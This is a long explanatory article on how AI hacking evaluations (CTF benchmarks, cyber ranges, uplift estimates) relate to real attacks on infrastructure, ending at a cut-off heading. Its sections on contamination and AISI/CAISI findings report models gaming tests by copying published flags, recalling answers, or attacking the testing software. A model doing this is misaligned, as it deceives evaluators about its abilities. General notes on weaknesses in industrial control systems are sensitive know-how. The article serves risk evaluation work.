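# From capture-the-flag scores to real attacks on infrastructure: what AI hacking tests show

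## What it means for a model to help an attacker

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read, write and run computer code. These skills help people both protect computers and break into them, so AI developers and government institutes test new models for hacking ability, often before release. Attacks on infrastructure such as power grids, water works and pipelines are a particular worry because they can injure people or stop services people depend on. But most of the tests use puzzles and simulated office networks. How useful a score is for judging a real attack on a power station depends on several steps of inference and on what "help" means.

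### Challenges, ranges and trials

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a sandboxed hacking exercise, run on an isolated system so it can't damage real systems. The organisers put a flaw into a program or a server and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind it. Recovering the flag solves the challenge, and a script can check the answer. One challenge typically exercises one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher. To test a model, testers add a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act, and tell the model to find the flag.

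That instruction makes the test unlike a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out in its guidance on cyber risk that real attackers work under ambiguous conditions, without anyone setting them a specific objective. Leading models also now score so high on many sets of challenges that the scores barely distinguish one model from another, which researchers call saturation.

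A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, used to test or train attackers and defenders. A model attacking a range has to find a way from one machine to the next, keep track of what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than single challenges, though the Forum warns that many contain no defenders. Both kinds of test measure what a model does alone. To find out whether it helps a person, researchers run a controlled trial, comparing the results of people who attempt a task with the model to those of people who attempt it with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

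### How industrial control differs from office computing

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor and run physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes building automation, transport systems and industrial control systems (ICS) in OT. ICS are the part of OT that controls a plant, a grid or a pipeline.

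The lowest level of such a system is a simple loop. A sensor measures, for example, the water level in a tank. A controller, which is a small special-purpose computer, compares the reading with the level engineers have set and sends a command to a pump or valve. The loop repeats mostly without human involvement, while operators supervise many loops at once.

Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as valves, so its security priorities differ from those of an office network. Information security departments usually put confidentiality first, whereas in OT, as Stouffer and colleagues describe it, safety comes first, then availability, then confidentiality. Restarting a controller, unlike restarting an office computer, can halt production, and plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Updates therefore arrive late, after long testing, or never. OT equipment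 lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes more than 20, compared with three to five for office equipment, so some plants run on operating systems that the vendor no longer supports. Many older devices lack encryption, error logs or password protection.

All of that helps an attacker to some extent, and plants have also become less isolated as they adopt ordinary network technology. But other features make an attack harder. Control networks often use proprietary protocols, and the hardware and software vary from site to site. According to the handbook, predicting what a command will do to a physical process often takes both an OT expert and an expert in that process.

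Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state, for example by shutting it down, when a sensor reading passes a fixed limit. Engineers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some modern designs let the two communicate. An intruder who has taken over a controller has therefore not necessarily caused damage.

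### Uplift, capability and risk

Uplift is the change in an attacker's chance of success, cost or speed that comes from having the model. For the chance of success it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success at the baseline)

Both probabilities are for the same attacker pursuing the same goal. A student who wants to deface a website and a military unit that wants to stop a power station will get different uplift from the same model, so an uplift figure has no definite meaning without a stated attacker and goal.

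The baseline is what the same attacker could do without the model, using the best other means available. Developers and researchers disagree about what it includes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the company's cyber threshold by the harm a model is expected to add compared with a baseline without generative AI. Amazon's threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum reprints, counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting only the "marginal risk" of models that anyone can download, which is the risk beyond what closed models or existing technology such as web search already create.

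Once several capable models are public, this choice can determine how much help a model appears to give. Each model may help an attacker a lot compared with having no AI, yet it adds very little to what the others already provide. Google also compares a model with others when deciding whether to release it, and considers the added risk likely to be low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but over a long series of releases attackers could become far stronger even if each model is only slightly better than the last.

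Capability is what a model can do by itself under test, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift. A highly capable model gives no uplift to a team that can already do the same things as quickly and cheaply. A model that could never finish an attack alone might still answer the one question a competent person is stuck on. Company ratings often describe capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" on its scale. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a goal. This criterion doesn't specify an attacker or a baseline.

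*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses the yearly risk from one type of attack as the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. A model can change any of the four. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance per attack), "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). The subtraction above measures only efficacy uplift.

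### A person with a model, and an agent on its own

A model can advise an attacker who does the work, or it can do the work itself as an agent, with the attacker supplying little more than a goal and money. Most developers treat these as separate dangers. The thresholds the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members mostly concern either significant help to people with limited expertise or entire attacks that a system carries out without a human.

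Uplift applies to both advisers and autonomous agents, because in either case one can ask what the same person would have achieved without the model. An adviser's usefulness depends on the person, who has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the instructions. With a fully autonomous agent, the user's skill matters much less, and the number of attempts depends more on the computing budget than on working hours. A trial with human volunteers could therefore underestimate how much an agent would help the same people, and an agent's score on a cyber range is poor evidence of how well a beginner would follow the same model's advice.

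It also matters whether the help goes to people who could already attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) separates "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a little help for many novices against help that lets one strong actor achieve much more, though arithmetic can show what the answer depends on.

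### From a flag to real harm

Someone who argues from a CTF score to a danger for infrastructure relies on five links, usually without listing them:

1. The flag reflects a skill. The model might instead have met a published solution during training.
2. The skill carries over to a whole intrusion, in which each step depends on earlier ones and nobody has guaranteed that a solution exists.
3. The intrusion gives the attacker control of a physical process, and does not end in the office network.
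4. Control of the process leads to real harm, in spite of safety systems, backup equipment and operators.
5. The model made the difference. The same attacker would have failed without it, or would have needed much more time or money.

Each link needs its own evidence. The second has received a good deal of attention. *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of simulated attacks from the security-testing company Irregular, tests models at three levels: a single task, a path of several steps, and a full campaign with many possible paths and obstacles. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own errors. It concludes that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. But these failures seem to suggest that such tests overestimate it, since a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its task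 scores imply. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on automated break-in tests and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability.

A model with a low score may still be able to help an attacker. The score may reflect a poor harness, and a person may be able to supply what the model lacks.

### A worked example

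Suppose an attack on an industrial site has three stages and fails if any stage fails. In this invented example, a novice's chances of getting through the stages are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02. If the stages are independent, the novice's chance of completing the attack is the product, 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. An expert team with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a 0.36 chance of completing it.

Suppose a new model is very good at the first stage, which is the kind of work that CTFs measure. With its help, the novice's chance of completing that stage rises to 0.9 and the expert team's to 0.98. Each of the 900 novices and 10 expert teams makes one attempt. The last column gives the expected number of successes, which is the average if the same year were repeated many times.

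| Attacker | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole attack | Attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, baseline | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 900 | 0.09 |
| Novices, help with stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 900 | 1.62 |
| Novices, help with stages 1 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 900 | 16.2 |
| Expert teams, baseline | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 10 | 3.6 |
| Expert teams, help with stage 1 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.392 | 10 | 3.92 |

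The novice's chance of success has grown eighteenfold but is still below one in five hundred, while the expert team's has grown by about a tenth. In absolute terms, each expert team gains far more from the model, 0.032 compared with 0.0017 for each novice. But there are so many novices that together they add about 1.5 expected successes, compared with about 0.3 for the expert teams. An attacker can become eighteen times more likely to succeed and still be almost certain to fail, which is one reason a multiplier is hard to interpret without its starting point.

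If the model also raises the novices' third stage from 0.02 to 0.2, they add about 16 expected successes instead of 1.5. The third stage was the bottleneck, a requirement that limits the whole attack however easy the other parts become. Because the stages' chances multiply, even a perfect model could raise the total by only a ninth by improving a stage at 0.9, but could raise it fiftyfold by improving a stage at 0.02. Murray and colleagues apply similar reasoning in their cyber models, where they do not estimate AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues instead look for bottlenecks in the stages that have traditionally demanded the most time, effort and knowledge.

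So this model could add two successful attacks or sixteen, depending on a stage that no CTF in the example measures. A better first-stage score would hardly change the estimate.

The other assumptions also affect the result. If a rival model on the market already takes novices to 0.85 at the first stage, the new one adds about 0.09 successes among them, not 1.5. If easier tools attract another 900 novices, total successes rise from 3.7 before the model to 7.2, but the success rate across all attempts falls from 0.41% to 0.40%, so tracking only the rate would miss the increase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates in dollars the harm that AI adds, avoids this problem by separating the success rate of the added attempts from the rate for all attackers. Counting successes also leaves out how much damage each attack does, and one successful attack by an expert team may do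 more than several by novices.

The example's weakest assumption is that the stages are independent. Real stages share causes, above all the attacker's skill, so people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the next. Suppose nine tenths of the 900 novices have no chance at any stage, and the remaining tenth have chances of 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.05, 0.1 and 0.02, but the group's overall chance is now 0.01 instead of 0.0001. If the model raises everyone's chance at the first stage to 0.9, the overall chance rises to 0.018. That is less than a twofold gain, compared with eighteenfold under independence, but it adds about seven expected successes rather than 1.5.

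Repeated attempts raise the same problem. Ten tries per novice would multiply the expected successes by ten if the tries were independent, but someone who failed for lack of knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, and their model can explicitly include a common cause such as skill. They leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of people who try, though they expect that more would try as the odds improved. Even accurate scores for each stage are therefore not enough to work out the chance that a whole attack succeeds, and a tester has to follow the same attacker from the first stage to the last.

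## What capture-the-flag scores measure

CTFs are convenient for testing AI models because a script can score them. But the script checks only the final answer, so a model can find the flag without using the skill the challenge's designer meant to test.

### How evaluators build and score a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. Many CTF benchmarks reuse challenges from past human competitions. Cybench, one of the most widely used, has 40. Other benchmarks are private, including a suite of 96 tasks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI uses 70 of these tasks to compare models over time. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 70 fall into four levels based on the experience a person would need: 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge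 of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten.

For each attempt the tester sets a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model works until it submits the flag, gives up or runs out. AISI makes several attempts at each task and reports the average success rate. Other testers count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, which can give a very different number. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

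1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds a fifth of the time therefore scores 20% by the first rule and, with five attempts, 67% by the second.

Capture-the-flag tests are cheap to run. An average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, even with a generous budget of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Evaluators don't have to recruit volunteers or grade written answers, and they can give every new model the same tasks as its predecessors. Old competitions also let them compare models with people. NYU CTF Bench, a benchmark included in the survey by He and colleagues, ranks models against 1,176 human teams.

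### Scores from 2024 to 2026

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the models it tested completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the end of 2025. Expert-level performance rose more abruptly. No model completed any of those tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. That figure is an average over few tasks, since the expert level is the smallest in the suite, but the improvement is hard to dispute.

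A month later, models had nearly reached the suite's maximum score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports results on the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. Models are also nearing the maximum score on companies' own tests. The security firm MindFort, quoting OpenAI's preview documentation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the hardest of OpenAI's internal CTFs, and calls the test saturated.

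Low CTF scores were reassuring because a model that couldn't solve an isolated beginners' puzzle was unlikely to break into a company by itself. A saturated score such as 97% gives no such reassurance, and it doesn't show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol in the "High" category for cybersecurity, but a test with only three points left to gain could hardly have separated a "High" model from a "Critical" one.

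AISI tries to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. It now deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate the figure. The limit keeps the estimates comparable over time but means they understate what the newest models can do.

The alternative is to build harder tests, but these don't stay useful for long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Harder tests do at least show differences between models again. The Decoder reported that in a July 2026 joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2,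 achieved none.

### How the models got their flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of CTF runs as well as the answers. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted 240 challenges from four public benchmarks. They recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts, each with a spending limit of $3.

For every run, the researchers put the model's actions in order and looked for the first one that exploited a weakness in the target and the first appearance of the flag. They credited an attack only if the model got the flag from the target after the exploit. Two AI judges from different developers labelled the logs. Security researchers then rechecked a sample of 92 without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none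 had.

| How the flag appeared | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave it up after an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The model worked it out in its reasoning, and a person confirmed this | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target showed it without any visible attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| The model remembered it or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags captured through a confirmed attack ranged from 62% on Cybench, whose scores many developers report, to 87% on the highest of the four benchmarks. Requiring a confirmed attack is a strict standard, because a model that works out the answer in its reasoning without running anything has arguably shown the skill. If those flags count, about 84% of the total were earned.

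Most of the unearned flags came from challenges that did not properly seal off the flag. Evaluators could not fix the problem by removing a few challenges, because only five exposed the flag to all six models. In 40% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, some models carried out an attack and others got the same flag without one. There is also no obvious shortcut to reading the logs. A simple keyword detector could not separate the two groups, since it marked as suspect 28% of the flags obtained through an attack and 29% of those obtained without one.

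Counting only confirmed attacks lowers every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points. The models recovered a flag in about three quarters of their attempts but carried out a confirmed attack in just over half. The correction also reorders the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order, and on one benchmark it was close to zero. For someone assessing risk, the reordering may matter less than the size of the correction, which is much too small to explain a rise from zero to 73%.

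### Answers from memory and from the web

In two of the study's logs, a model scored without attacking anything. In one, the model could not download the file the challenge was about, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In the other, the model could not reach the target, found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag.

Researchers call this contamination, and its effect on a score is easy to work out. Suppose a model can really solve a fraction a of the challenges, and that it can remember or find the answers to a fraction m of the rest. Its score is then

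a + (1 − a) × m

Suppose contamination, meaning that solutions appeared in the training data, lets models pass a quarter of the challenges they couldn't otherwise solve. A model that can solve 40% of the challenges without it then scores 55%, and one that can solve 90% scores 92.5%. Contamination therefore raises the scores of weak models most and makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

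Only 17 of the 1,056 flags in the study came from memory or an outside source, which suggests that m is small. But the study could detect recall only when a model remembered the flag itself. If a model remembers someone else's solution and repeats the steps, its log looks like a genuine attack. This kind of recall could be much more common, and it is doubtful that it would help against an unfamiliar system.

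One way to check whether agents are relying on memory is to compare old challenges with new ones. Milner and colleagues report that agents in CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark that uses live competitions, solved 14.4% of a reused set but only 6.3% of live challenges. When the benchmark's developers gave an agent web search, the score rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several submitted flags came from public solutions. The live challenges may have been harder, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to memory. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released later in 2026, showed a larger drop. It scored 100% on an exploitation benchmark and 39% on one rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

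In live contests, however, there are no existing solutions for a model to remember. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite competitions. In one of the year's hardest, it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and between two of the world's top ten teams. So a good part of the skill is real, even if an old benchmark exaggerates it.

In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched logs from its past evaluations for flags that models had obtained by cheating. On Cybench, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a published solution and one in which the older model o3 had done so. It found no such cases for the other models it checked. Models often tried to guess flags but never succeeded. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common.

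AISI came to a similar view in July 2026, when it reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, for example by searching for solutions or attacking the testing software instead of the target (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Staff manually review the transcripts before AISI publishes a score, and to its knowledge no cheating has inflated the published figures. The 73% for Mythos Preview is therefore better protected against cheating than a typical score on a public benchmark, where the questions and often the answers are online.

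### What the exercise leaves out

Even a fully earned flag comes from an artificial situation. In a CTF the model is given a target, whereas an intruder has to choose a victim and work out which of its many machines matter. That might take a lot of work, since the models in the trace study spent 52% of their steps examining a target they had already been given. They spent 15% exploiting it and less than 2% on anything that follows a successful break-in. On a company network, much of the attack would still remain after the break-in.

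The model also knows that a flaw exists, so it makes sense to keep trying, and the flag confirms when the attack has worked. Without that guarantee, an attacker has to decide when to give up and can waste more time on false leads. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models whether samples of code contained a flaw. The models wrongly reported flaws in 15% to 46% of the samples that had none. In a second test, on five web applications containing 118 known flaws, models found only 4% to 8% of the flaws, or 10% to 19% with specialised tools. Low detection rates matter less to an attacker than to an auditor, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The researchers develop their own security models, which performed best in the comparison.

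In most CTFs, nobody defends the target. PACEbench, a 2025 test covered in He and colleagues' survey, put a protective filter in front of some of its targets, and every agent scored zero on those tasks. Today's models are far stronger, but a model can get better at breaking in without getting better at avoiding detection. In autumn 2026, Irregular measured a sharp rise in overall cyber capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but their evasion scores were nearly the same, at 51% and 52% (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

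A model can also try a hundred wrong approaches in a capture-the-flag test and lose only tokens. In a real network, any of them might alert the defenders, who could then close the opening for good. The formula for repeated attempts then no longer applies, because an early failure lowers the odds of later tries. A model with a 20% success rate per attempt may have an overall chance of success much closer to 20% than to 67%.

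### From puzzles to published flaws

*CVE-Bench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure how much of this skill carries over to real software. It consists of 40 published flaws in web applications, all from the US government's vulnerability database and rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Each application runs in a sandbox. The agent receives a description of the flaw in one version of the test and has to find the flaw itself in the other.

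The best results in March 2025 were 12.5% with the description and 10% without it, according to the history of scores in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt during a task. According to Dahiya and colleagues, success rates on CTFs are 3.5 to 6 times those on these real flaws.

Dividing a CTF score by four or five no longer gives a reliable estimate of performance on real software. Even a perfect CTF score divided by 3.5 gives only 29%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on real software in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), as cited in *CyberEvolver*. The 2025 gap between CTF and real-software scores now looks like a delay of about a year.

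The 90% should also be discounted somewhat. It covers 34 of the 40 tasks and comes from the first version of the benchmark, in which auditors later found faults. An agent passes by causing a specified effect on the server, such as making it unresponsive, and CAISI found that several models had done this without using the intended flaw. The benchmark's developers have since closed loopholes of this kind. The flaws were also public, so later models' training data could have included descriptions of them. It is unclear how much of the rise from 12.5% to 90% these problems explain, but loopholes alone are unlikely to account for most of it, since the weaker agents of 2025 could have used them too.

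Tests on up-to-date software avoid part of the problem. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges have models attack current, commonly used systems under controlled conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model had low success rates on them. GPT-6 Astra, which followed within months, consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. A model can evidently score near the top on CTF tests before making most of its progress on real systems.

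### When a score is too low

The errors described so far mostly make models look more dangerous than they are, but a badly equipped test can make them look less dangerous. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026, the same month as AISI's 73% result, reported that AI agents could barely get through easy challenges. The team, at Delft University of Technology, ran ten models on ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty in a benchmark called DeepRed. In early trials no model captured a final flag, so an ordinary pass-or-fail score would have been zero.

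The team therefore used partial credit. It divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as getting a first foothold on the machine. An AI summariser condensed the log, and an AI judge used the summary to decide which checkpoints the model had reached. The best model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the worst completed 5%. Partial credit matters for uplift because a person might finish what a model has started. The AI grading needs careful checking, though. The best combination of summariser and judge agreed fairly well with human graders, but every judge did worse than chance when it used summaries from one of the summarisers.

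Several choices held the scores down. A price limit excluded the most expensive models. All ten models ran in the same harness, which may have suited some better than others. Each run stopped after 60 actions, whereas Irregular allows up to 1,000 turns in its long tests. But a higher limit would probably not have helped these models much, since they made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost or repeat failed commands. The low scores seem to reflect the choice of models at least as much as the limits on each run.

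Stronger models make use of a larger token budget. In the tests that AISI and Irregular ran in March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when given 50 million. The higher figure is more relevant for judging risk, because a criminal with $60 to spend on a run is not bound by an evaluator's limit.

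A CTF can also be harder than a real attack. A challenge typically has one intended way in and no employees to deceive, while a real attacker can pick the weakest of many organisations and use any opening they find.

CTFs have tracked general skill over time reasonably well. They rank models in broadly the same order as longer tests do. On AISI's short tasks, for example, GLM-5.2 performed like a model released four months before it, and on AISI's simulated networks it performed like one released seven months before it. The pace of improvement is also similar to that in ordinary programming. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the research organisation METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact rate depends on the test, however. For models of the past year,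 AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

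## Tests on company networks

A model that does well on separate hacking tasks may still fail to break into a company, because an intrusion requires chaining dozens of them together. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this. In AISI's ranges, the model starts with access to the network and has to work through the whole chain from there.

Attackers often reach an infrastructure operator's industrial equipment through its office network. When AISI first tried Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a range with a simulated plant, the model got stuck among the office machines, so AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the plant.

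### Why a chain is harder than its links

Suppose a model gets through each step of an attack 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is

0.95^32 = 0.19

Now suppose the model notices every failure and gets one fresh try at the step, with the same odds. It then fails a step only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, and its chance of finishing is

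0.9975^32 = 0.92

The model is no better at any one step, but it finishes almost five times as often. In practice, second tries help less than this, because the same failure tends to recur. Still, a range score depends heavily on how well a model notices and repairs its mistakes, which it has little chance to do in a short challenge.

Models have recently improved a lot at this. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's set of simulated attacks. It counts only runs that a model completes from start to finish, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. Irregular later measured 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

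### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimated in one publication that a human expert would need 14 hours, and in another that they would need 20.

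AISI's paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The table combines the paper's results with those AISI published in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
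| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Some steps take much longer than others, so the share of steps completed can overstate how much of the work a model has done. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. By the paper's estimate, an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps, or 43% of the 14 hours needed for all 32. The remaining ten would take the expert an average of about 48 minutes each, roughly three times as long as the others.

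Mythos Preview's runs also varied widely around their average of 22 steps. Three completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, just past the halfway point.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to the news site Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs are too few to establish that the newer version's improvement from three to six is real. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of at least three would still turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, provides better evidence. Epoch AI found that two versions of the model had been circulating under the same name, an early one roughly as capable as GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that Anthropic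 gave to partner companies in April. On the index, the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains are not limited to a single family of models. An attacker who loses access to one company's model could therefore look for similar help elsewhere.

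An attacker whose model succeeds in three runs out of ten can try again after a failure. OpenAI counts each of its 15 internal ranges as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model with a 30% chance of success per run would pass The Last Ones 99.7% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

### What more tokens buy

Giving a model ten times as many tokens, 100 million instead of 10 million, increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The relationship was log-linear, as on AISI's single tasks, with each tenfold increase adding about the same number of steps:

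steps = a + b × log10(tokens)

For Opus 4.6, b is about 6, the difference between 9.8 and 16 steps. The researchers saw no sign of a plateau. They note that the person running the model needs no technical skill to increase the budget, which means an attacker can partly replace knowledge with money.

A larger token budget can only partly make up for a weaker model. Increasing the budget tenfold added about as many steps as switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but only Mythos Preview finished the attack. By the same formula, at six steps per tenfold increase, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times the 100 million tokens to get from 16 steps to 32, and probably more, since the later steps are harder. Mythos Preview reached 32 within the original 100 million, and AISI expected it to do better still with more.

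### Planted flaws and real ones

The Last Ones has two weaknesses as evidence about real companies. Its designers built in a route for the model to find, and the network is barely defended. AISI pointed out in April that the range had no active defenders or defensive software and that setting off alerts carried no penalty. It concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

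A harder range gave worse results in June. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes web software with real flaws and puts defences on the target machines. The models completed a fair share of the tasks, and some found flaws that the designers had not included. But results varied a lot from run to run, and the models struggled with long chains of actions after the first break-in. Under defensive pressure, they also left signs that a security team could have noticed.

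In August, the consulting firm Booz Allen tried to separate planted flaws from real ones. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the firm tested 18 American and Chinese models and scored each out of 100, averaging two parts. One part measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage intrusion into a defended company network, with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen took the results from the network's logs, so a model could not score by falsely claiming success. The other part measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs, which are in the form a computer runs, without the readable source code.

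Claude Mythos scored highest with 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 38. Four models reached the last stage of the intrusion at least once. Mythos was the only one that reached it in every attempt with the stolen login, and the only one that succeeded from outside without the login.

Booz Allen reports that models of every origin scored close to the maximum on the planted flaw. But all nine frontier models that it tested through the developers' online services scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw. One of them examined the right part of the program and judged it safe. If this pattern holds generally, a test with planted flaws can make a model look ready for real software when it isn't.

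The contrast is less clear in the published results. Booz Allen also writes that Anthropic's frontier models identified the real flaw and that Mythos 5 exploited it, so the nine zeros presumably exclude those models. Eight of the 18 models have a total of zero for finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with all of them scoring almost perfectly on the planted one. The planted flaw was also in a small program and the real one in a large, complex library, so the models may have failed because of the amount of code rather than because the flaw wasn't planted. The test used only one real flaw, and others might have been easier.

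Booz Allen also found that a good harness can matter as much as the model inside it. The firm sells cyber services to the US government, and its publication recommends binding deadlines for infrastructure operators and more government testing, which would probably increase demand for such services. This commercial interest is a reason to rely on its scores more than on its forecast that most models will manage a full intrusion within six months. The same caution applies to its claim that countermeasures aimed at AI attackers cut their success by more than 95% in its own tests. The publication gives no details of those tests.

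### Zero Energy

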